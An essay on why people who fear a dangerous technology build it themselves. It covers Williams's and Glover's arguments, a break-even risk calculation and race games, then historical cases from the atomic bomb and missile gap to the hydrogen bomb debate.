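# Why people who fear a technology often build it instead of opposing it

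## The argument for building it yourself

People who think a technology is dangerous can refuse to work on it, campaign against it, work on protection from it, or build it themselves. Physicists who dreaded the atomic bomb worked on the first one because they feared that Germany would build one first. Several of the companies that now make the most capable AI systems were founded by people who had warned that such systems might escape human control.

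People who build a technology they fear tend to reason that it is coming whatever any one person does, and that some of those who might build it are careless or hostile, so someone careful should build it rather than leave it to them. Sam Altman made this argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, some months before they and others founded OpenAI. In this report, "the case for building" means this argument, and a "careful party" is an actor that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it would handle the technology more safely than its rivals. Philosophers examined a smaller version of the argument in the 1970s, involving a single chemist instead of a company.

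### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a man called George who has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. That zeal alarms the older man, which is part of why he wants George there.

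A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious. On this view people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. Williams objected that it leaves out a belief most of us hold, that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is a commitment, one of the things his life is about. Williams wrote that it is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity" to demand that George set this commitment aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have the best consequences.

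Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong in George's case, but he did not think integrity should always come first. In a companion example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one himself. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it. He thought it worth exploring whether it matters that Jim's captives are actual people in front of him, while other potential victims are hypothetical or in the future. Most of the people a careful weapons scientist or AI company hopes to save are hypothetical or in the future.

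Jonathan Glover gave the consequentialist reply in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which later appeared in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. He saw that if "someone else will do it" were a good excuse, it would also cover hired killers and camp guards, since someone will always take those jobs. But he refused to rule it out on principle, and argued instead that it ignores most of the consequences. A scientist who joins the weapons laboratory gives up useful research he could have done elsewhere. He lends the field some standing among colleagues who respect him, and he loses the effect that a refusal on principle might have had on them. If he goes on campaigning against such work, he will look like a hypocrite. And if he plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he has to lie every day, and may start lying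 outside the laboratory too.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover called them spirals and gave the example of a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying lowers confidence and so leads others to stop. Refusals to work on a weapon could spread in the same way, so a refusal that looks pointless on its own could still matter.

Glover conceded that for some people, such as an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects may be too small to outweigh the good of keeping the zealot out. He held that the argument stands in such a case, and that a person who refuses anyway is keeping his hands clean while others suffer for it. He added, half joking, that philosophers should perhaps not advertise this. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, explains the worry that people would rationalise terrible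 behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. Experimenters have since tested how readily people rationalise in this way.

How much George would achieve depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if he did not. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) measures a worker's contribution as the difference between what she achieves and what her replacement would have achieved. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, she adds one. This reasoning can also count in favour of harmful work. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews.

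George and Schindler are poor models for the founder of a laboratory, though. Each would fill a position that already exists and so keep a worse person out of it. Founding a new laboratory keeps nobody out and gives the zealot a competitor. George and Schindler also do good by working slowly, while a careful founder who hopes to lead has to work fast.

### Five premises and three alternatives

"Someone else will do it" is therefore only part of the case for building. The full case depends on five claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

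1. **The technology is coming anyway.** Timing matters here as well as certainty. If the alternative is that a rival builds it in twenty years, staying out buys twenty years.
2. **It matters who builds it.** If every builder would lose control of the thing in the same way, a careful one gains nothing by being first.
3. **We would be more careful.** This has to be true of what the builder does under pressure, after it has acquired investors or a government sponsor.
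4. **Being among the leaders brings influence.** Rivals may copy a leader's precautions, and governments may listen to it.
5. **Our entry does not make the others much faster or more reckless.**

The builders' claim to be more careful than their rivals is the easiest for them to believe and the hardest for them to check. Several rivals can each enter the field to restrain the others, but they cannot all be the most careful. The work may also change the people who do it. MacAskill takes seriously the risk that idealists in lucrative careers will adopt their colleagues' outlook, and suggests that they bind themselves in advance with a public pledge or even a legal deed.

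One more entrant to a crowded field may speed up the others only slightly, but an argument of Glover's implies that it is still responsible for its share of the speedup. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Instead of each stealing one villager's lunch, the bandits each take one bean from every bowl. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm.

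Even if all five claims hold, a careful party has other options. It could abstain. It could oppose the technology, trying to stop or delay it by refusing to work on it, persuading peers to refuse, or seeking a moratorium, law or treaty. Or it could build defences, such as vaccines against an engineered disease or methods for detecting misuse, without adding to the danger. Builders often compare their plan only with abstaining, which is the weakest of the three alternatives.

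### A break-even condition

Some simple arithmetic shows how the premises interact. The figures are an illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real case. Let r0 be the risk of disaster if the careful party stays out. If it enters, it has a chance q of leading, and the risk is then c. Otherwise a rival leads, and the risk is r1, which may differ from r0 because the entry has changed the contest. Entry makes the world safer only if

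q·c + (1 − q)·r1 < r0

Suppose that r0, the risk if the careful party stays out, is 20%, that the party would lower the risk to 10% if it led, and that it has a one in three chance of leading. Suppose also that its entry makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk to 25%. The risk after entry is a third of 10% plus two thirds of 25%, or 20%, so joining the field doesn't reduce the risk even though the careful party is twice as safe as the field it joined.

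If the rivals' risk had stayed at 20%, entry would have cut the total to 16.7%. If instead the company overrates its own caution, and the true value of c is 16%, the total rises to 22% and the world would be safer without the company. The limit is especially tight for a company that is unlikely to lead. With one chance in ten of leading, it can raise its rivals' risk by barely one percentage point before it does net harm. But if rivals adopt the newcomer's precautions, r1 can fall below r0, and then entry helps even if the newcomer never leads. The case for entry therefore depends heavily on r1, which researchers try to derive from the players' incentives using formal models of races.

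The condition also compares entry only with abstaining. If the same people and money would have reduced the risk to 17% through opposition, then entering is a mistake even if it reduces the risk to 18%.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the calculation looks easy. The United States is on the verge of building artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. This decision depends mainly on two features of the example. The United States is about to finish, so q is in effect 1, and the 20% combines the risk of defeat by a rival with the risk of disaster for all humanity. Someone who cared only about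 human survival would have to separate those risks, and would choose not to build if less than half of the 20% were risk to humanity.

### Two games

The argument so far treats the rivals' behavior as fixed, but they may be reasoning the same way about the careful party. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, describes how this can go wrong. A company might think its own system is worse than no system, but still want to win because it thinks the rival's system is even worse. If all the companies think this way, they end up with something none of them wanted. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had reached an agreement.

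Two quite different games fit that description. The payoffs in the tables below are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

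The second is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It differs only in that building alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because even an unopposed winner might lose control of what it made.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. It is stable for both to restrain or for both to build, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

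The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to restrain doesn't help even when both sides believe it, because each gains by breaking it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a law with penalties. In the assurance game, good information can be enough. With the payoffs above, A should restrain once it is more than 50% confident that B will. Katzke and Futerman use an assurance game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, building alone 2, a race 1, and restraining alone 0. Those payoffs lower the threshold to one in nine, so even quite unreliable inspections could sustain a treaty. Askell and colleagues add that any change solving a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but the reverse is often false.

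The difference matters for the premise that the technology is coming anyway, because in an assurance game that belief can be self-fulfilling. If a careful party builds because it expects others to, they see evidence that restraint has failed, which gives them good reason to build too.

The game the parties are in depends partly on how bad they think the danger is. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, because it would threaten even the winner with war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that two nearly level states both race when neither fears a loss of control very much. As the harm they expect from losing control rises, mutual restraint becomes stable if they trust each other, and if they expect enough harm, each would pause even without trust. In one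 case with unequal rivals, the leader is willing to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

If the danger is small, there may be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always skip precautions earn more than two who always take them, unless the risk of ruin that a player can accumulate exceeds about 13%. People who disagree about whether to build may be disagreeing about how large the risk is.

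### Four questions for each case

We can test the premises better with historical cases than with arithmetic, because the record sometimes shows what the rivals were doing. For any careful party that built a technology, the first question is whether the technology was coming anyway, and what the builder could have known about that at the time. The second is whether the builder was more careful in practice, judged by its conduct once caution required sacrifices. The third is whether its entry sped up the others.

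The argument for building also depends on whether the builder could stop later. The break-even condition covers a single decision, but building takes years, and the reasons for it can disappear in that time, for example if a feared rival turns out to have given up. George could resign from the laboratory on the day he learned that the zealous chemist had found other work. An organisation with thousands of staff, a government sponsor or investors to repay may not be able to quit so easily, and if it can't, its first estimate of the danger has to be right.

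## The atomic bomb and the missile gap: races the rival was not running

Leo Szilárd, who did more than anyone to interest the American government in an atomic bomb, had first tried to keep the idea secret. A Hungarian physicist, he left Germany for England in 1933 to escape the Nazis. That year, while waiting to cross a London street, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later recalled, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that he had imagined an element whose atoms would split when hit by one neutron and release two, so a large enough mass would sustain the reaction. He did not yet know which element might do this.

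Szilárd feared the consequences from the start. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he patented the idea of a chain reaction, the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that most people would think it too early to act until it was too late. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time. Some also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

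### The attempt at secrecy

In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. If the splitting also released neutrons, uranium might sustain a chain reaction. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilárd later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down the danger, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

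By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission released neutrons. Szilárd and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold back the results. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and the *Physical Review* delayed the papers. Then they learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had just published the same discovery. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because they would see his results while he could not see theirs.

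Szilárd's friends now proposed a workable scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected the main British journals to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that they could keep the secret but agreed to try. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan, which left only the French to agree.

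Joliot refused, partly because he believed in open science. He and his colleagues also thought that a bomb was many years away and that nuclear power was much closer. They would need money to develop nuclear power, and they might not get it if they lost the credit for a discovery. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a secrecy pact. As far as they knew, its backers were two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and Fermi had recently written to Joliot about his own uranium work without mentioning secrecy. A misleading press release had also persuaded them that the Americans had already leaked the main result.

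In April 1939, the French group published another paper, which reported that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, physicists wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Official research soon began in both countries, and Weart thinks the paper may have encouraged Soviet research as well. Most of the people Szilárd needed had agreed to his plan, but it failed partly because the last group did not trust the others to keep their word.

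Secrecy came a year later, in the summer of 1940, when the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which withheld the sensitive ones. Szilárd had already persuaded his colleagues to suppress Fermi's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and the measurement suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Weart suggested that publishing it might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

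Later work makes that unlikely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the German experiment with modern data. The best German graphite contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. German army reviewers knew about the boron by 1942 and judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and knowing Fermi's number would not have given Germany that material.

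In June 1940, despite censorship, two physicists at Berkeley published a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, a bomb material that a reactor could make. German physicists read it, but according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), their programme did nothing with it. So the secrecy of 1940 probably did little to hold Germany back, though publication in 1939 had helped start official work there.

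### The Einstein letter and the British memorandum

In July 1939, when secrecy seemed hopeless, Szilárd did calculations that made a reactor of uranium and graphite look promising. He began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove out to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, suggested writing to President Roosevelt instead. Szilárd drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it.

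The letter achieved less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 for graphite and other expenses. Szilárd later complained that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 to the spring of 1940. In February 1940 he wrote a paper on how to build a reactor. Although he had pleaded with Joliot a year earlier not to publish, he now threatened to publish his own paper to get the work moving, and Einstein let the White House know that it would appear in print unless the government intervened.

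A stronger push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote the first sound explanation of how to build a bomb small enough to use. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940), they estimated that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 would explode with the force of a thousand tons of dynamite. They put the quantity of uranium far too low, but the physics was essentially right. They warned that wind would spread the radioactivity and that the bomb could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians, which they wrote "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

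They recommended building it all the same. They had no evidence of a German bomb, but the relevant theory was public and Germany might well be working on one. No shelter would protect people against it, so the best reply would be to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. Making the material would take months at least, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. Britain should therefore begin at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

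This is a narrower argument than the case for building. It requires only that Britain have a bomb by the time Germany does, not that Britain be first or more careful than anyone else. But it depends heavily on Germany building one, and Frisch and Peierls suggested ways to check. Intelligence officers could watch the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and German purchases abroad, and find out what Klaus Clusius was doing, since he had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They also urged the government to keep the memorandum secret, in case a rumour set some German scientist thinking along the right lines. That secret may have mattered more than the graphite, since Popp and colleagues consider the lack of any German equivalent of the memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb.

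The memorandum led Britain to set up a committee on the bomb, and American scientists learned of the committee's work. In October 1941 Roosevelt approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project.

### What Germany was doing

The German army took charge of uranium research when the war began in September 1939, and for the next two years German and American scientists were at a similar stage. In December 1941 the German advance stalled outside Moscow, and the army decided to support only research that would produce results in time to be used in the war. Its reviewers concluded in February 1942 that uranium research would not, and the army handed the project to a civilian research council, where it continued on a small scale. In June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, also concluded that a bomb was impractical and backed the V-2 rocket instead.

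Germany's reasons for not building a bomb were mostly practical. The physicists told Speer that it would take three or four years, and Germany was short of materials, labour and time. Popp and colleagues put the whole wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project 2 billion dollars.

Historians still argue over whether the German physicists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that they worked as hard as they could with what they had, though the state never made the industrial effort a bomb would have needed. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never began a bomb programme. The Germans did no work on the fast-neutron chain reaction in uranium-235 that a uranium bomb depends on. Popp and colleagues judge that such a bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that a crash programme begun by about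 the middle of 1940 might just have produced a few plutonium bombs. So the Allies' fear was not absurd, but no one in Germany was pursuing a bomb on the scale they feared.

American fear peaked in mid-1942, just after the German army had withdrawn from Germany's uranium project. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists were as clever as his own and had started sooner. His fear seems to have been sincere, but it also supported his wish to speed up his own programme.

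German physics journals contained better evidence. Peierls studied them in the first years of the war and found no sign of a large project, which he called "on the whole" reassuring. During the war they carried some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people a bomb programme would almost certainly have needed, such as Werner Heisenberg. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, though he added that the ignorance might be faked.

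British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressmen that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November a scientific mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves's standard of proof was so high that he seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945.

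### Leaving Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the work for the same reason Frisch and Peierls gave. In his 1985 essay, quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled persuading himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. He never imagined the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans.

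*Rotblat Account*, a later part of the essay republished by the Nuclear Museum, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day in the fight against Germany. Over the following months he also saw that the war in Europe would be over before the bomb was ready. If the Americans needed so long with all their resources, he reasoned, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. He still stayed for most of the year because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, as he says in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up long before, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

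Almost nobody else left for that reason, though many had joined because of Germany. When Rotblat talked to colleagues about it, the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

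Glover argued that one person's refusal can lead others to refuse, but Rotblat's departure had little chance of doing so because his colleagues did not know why he left. When he asked to leave, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, and the chief of intelligence admitted that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

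Other scientists stayed and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, wrote the Franck Report. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and damage the chances of international control. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could see no demonstration likely to end the war.

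In July Szilárd circulated a petition, which 70 scientists signed. They asked that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them, and that President Truman make the decision himself. The final version is dated 17 July, the day after the first test, and Truman never saw it. Officials had needed these physicists to begin the project in 1939 and 1941, but the physicists had finished the work by the time of the petition.

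### The missile gap

Thirteen years later, another group of experts became convinced that the United States was losing a race. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked for the Air Force. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay warning AI researchers against a similar mistake, compares the two cases and draws mainly on Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, for the second.

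According to the secret forecasts Ellsberg saw that summer, the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, possibly sooner, and thousands later in the decade. That many missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg, who had written a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944, now worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a Soviet attack. He and a colleague turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. He recalled a sense of mission among people who believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the President.

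The real Soviet force was tiny. Ellsberg remembered learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Belfield gives four as the official estimate of June 1961, but that seems to be a mistake. A memorandum from that September, published by the State Department, puts the June estimate at 50 to 100 launchers, with estimates within the intelligence community ranging from "a few" to 125. Later that month, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gave a revised estimate of 10 to 25. By either the revised official figure or Ellsberg's, the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

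The forecasts went wrong because analysts could see few Soviet missiles and had little evidence of Soviet plans. In one earlier estimate, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would theoretically need for a first salvo against American bomber bases. Compton had filled the gap in his knowledge in much the same way in 1942, by working out what a capable and determined enemy ought to be doing. Khrushchev made the forecasts worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

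The discovery also made Ellsberg doubt that the Soviet government was bent on conquest like Hitler's, because it could have built many more missiles in those years and had chosen not to. He concluded that he and his colleagues had been "working conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem" and had made the world less safe. American plans changed much less. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the missile programme was now too large, since its planners had relied on exaggerated estimates. But according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, a meeting that November still set the target at 1,200 ICBMs.

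### Did the experts mainly bring the weapons forward?

Belfield argues that the experts' work mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, since neither rival was racing to build them. He suggests that the scientists may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade and that the missile experts brought the ICBM forward by about five years.

Belfield's argument about the bomb starts from its cost. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He credits espionage for how quickly the Soviet Union caught up, in 1949, and without the American project there would have been much less to steal. Klaus Fuchs, who helped Peierls survey the German journals, later passed designs from Los Alamos to Moscow. In Belfield's most hopeful scenario, the bomb arrives only after Stalin's death in 1953, when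 international control might have had a better chance.

But someone would have built an atomic bomb eventually. Britain had its own programme before the United States had a serious one, and the Soviet Union began a small one during the war. Physicists everywhere knew about fission, and Frisch and Peierls had worked out the essentials of a bomb in a few days. A decade's delay is therefore possible but only a guess, and a delay of a few years seems easier to defend. It is also hard to credit Szilárd personally with much of the speeding up. His letter led to a committee and $6,000, and the British work would probably have reached Washington without it. The scientists as a group mattered far more, because the project could not have succeeded without them.

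A later bomb also might not have been safer. If several countries had developed it at once in the 1950s, the first war in which anyone used it might have involved many bombs on both sides.

The claim about missiles is weaker. By Belfield's own timeline, an American missile test failed in June 1957, before the first Soviet success and before anyone spoke of a missile gap. The United States was already developing an ICBM, so the false alarm probably affected how many it built more than when it built the first. The Soviet Union also did not stay out of the race for five years. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number of operational Soviet launchers at 105 to 120 by October 1963, at sites begun before December 1961. Some of those may have been a response to the American build-up, but the estimate does not show how many.

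The usual defence of the scientists is that they acted reasonably on what they knew. According to the Nuclear Museum, scientists in Germany had discovered fission, Heisenberg was still there, and many people believed Germany was as much as two years ahead. Wellerstein thinks the fear was arguably justified until 1942, and Belfield himself says the scientists were arguably right to begin. Rabi's remark about a 10% chance applies here too, since even a 10% chance that Hitler alone would have an atomic bomb was worth a great deal to prevent. This justifies starting the project in 1940 or 1941, but it is a much weaker reason for carrying on unchanged in late 1944, when the chance had fallen close to zero. By then, as Popp and colleagues observe, the project had cost so much that stopping was out of the question.

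Two cases also can't show how often experts imagine races that aren't happening. When a reader made this objection, Belfield agreed and said he had meant the stories as a warning, not as a general pattern. He adds the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but the Soviet Union had about thirty of the feared model. He also gives an example of Americans underestimating the Soviet Union. Officials expected it to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That surprise set off the argument over whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

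## The hydrogen bomb: scientists who opposed it and then worked on it

After the Soviet test of August 1949, several American physicists proposed answering it with a far bigger bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse. Its main fuel is deuterium, a cheap, heavy form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium makes a larger explosion, so the weapon's power has no natural limit. Scientists expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area.

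According to The New York Review of Books, the first recorded recommendation to build the hydrogen bomb came on 5 October from Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. He wanted a commitment comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic weapons. The leading physicists Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller soon joined him. The Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to go ahead.

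### The advice of October 1949

Those advisers were the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of its nine members, including Fermi, Rabi and James Conant, the president of Harvard, met at the end of October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight nevertheless advised against an all-out programme. They wanted more atomic bombs instead, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

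The members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the proposed hydrogen bomb, or Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex stating that it "should never be produced". They argued that it would be useful only for devastating vast areas and might become a weapon of genocide. They did not think an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from building one. The six believed that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the United States could set an example of limits on war by renouncing the weapon.

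Fermi and Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but they made their renunciation conditional. They wanted the President to declare that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon either. The pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test a Super before relying on it and others would probably detect the test. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi in effect treated the problem as an assurance game.

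*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the debate, finds gaps in both positions. The committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, and its members did not explain why they now opposed it. Fermi and Rabi thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, but did not explain why America would then need a Super if the Soviets built one. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later gave Conant, who had told him that the bomb would be built "over my dead body", much of the credit for changing his mind.

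### Truman's decision

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral argument against the Super. He wrote to Truman that one Super might burn 1,000 square miles, but so might 143 atomic bombs, and he saw no ethical difference between them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. After listening to Oppenheimer, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a colleague how setting an example could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm.

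The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against the Super in November 1949, but by late January two of the three opponents were wavering. Truman approved the project in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, announced it the same day, and forbade officials and advisers to discuss it. In a poll taken that week, 73% of Americans supported him, though about half said they would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68% favoured trying for international control before going ahead, although most expected the attempt to fail.

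The day after his announcement, Truman learned of Klaus Fuchs's spying at Los Alamos. On 10 March, partly because of the alarm over Fuchs, he secretly ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew whether one could work. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had given much away, since there had been little useful information about the Super to steal in 1946.

### Teller, Fermi and Bethe

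Teller had wanted to build the hydrogen bomb since 1942. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, they could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years". This is the first premise of the case for building, but Teller did not dread the weapon as people who accept that premise usually do. He was much more afraid of a Soviet lead, which he thought would leave America's position "hopeless". After Truman's decision he called physicists back to the weapons laboratories and told them that it was not the scientist's job to decide whether the bomb should be built.

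Teller had begun recruiting in the autumn of 1949. In an interview published by Web of Stories, he recalled that he went first to Fermi, who said he would not work on the bomb and hoped it would fail. Teller then approached Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe was tempted, but he refused after talking it over with a fellow physicist, Victor Weisskopf. They agreed that even if America won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, what remained would not be "the world we want to preserve".

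In February 1950 he told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", though he added that a war might change his decision. He wrote articles against it and joined eleven other prominent physicists in asking the United States to promise never to use it first. The only argument he accepted for building it was that the Soviets might get it first and force America to surrender.

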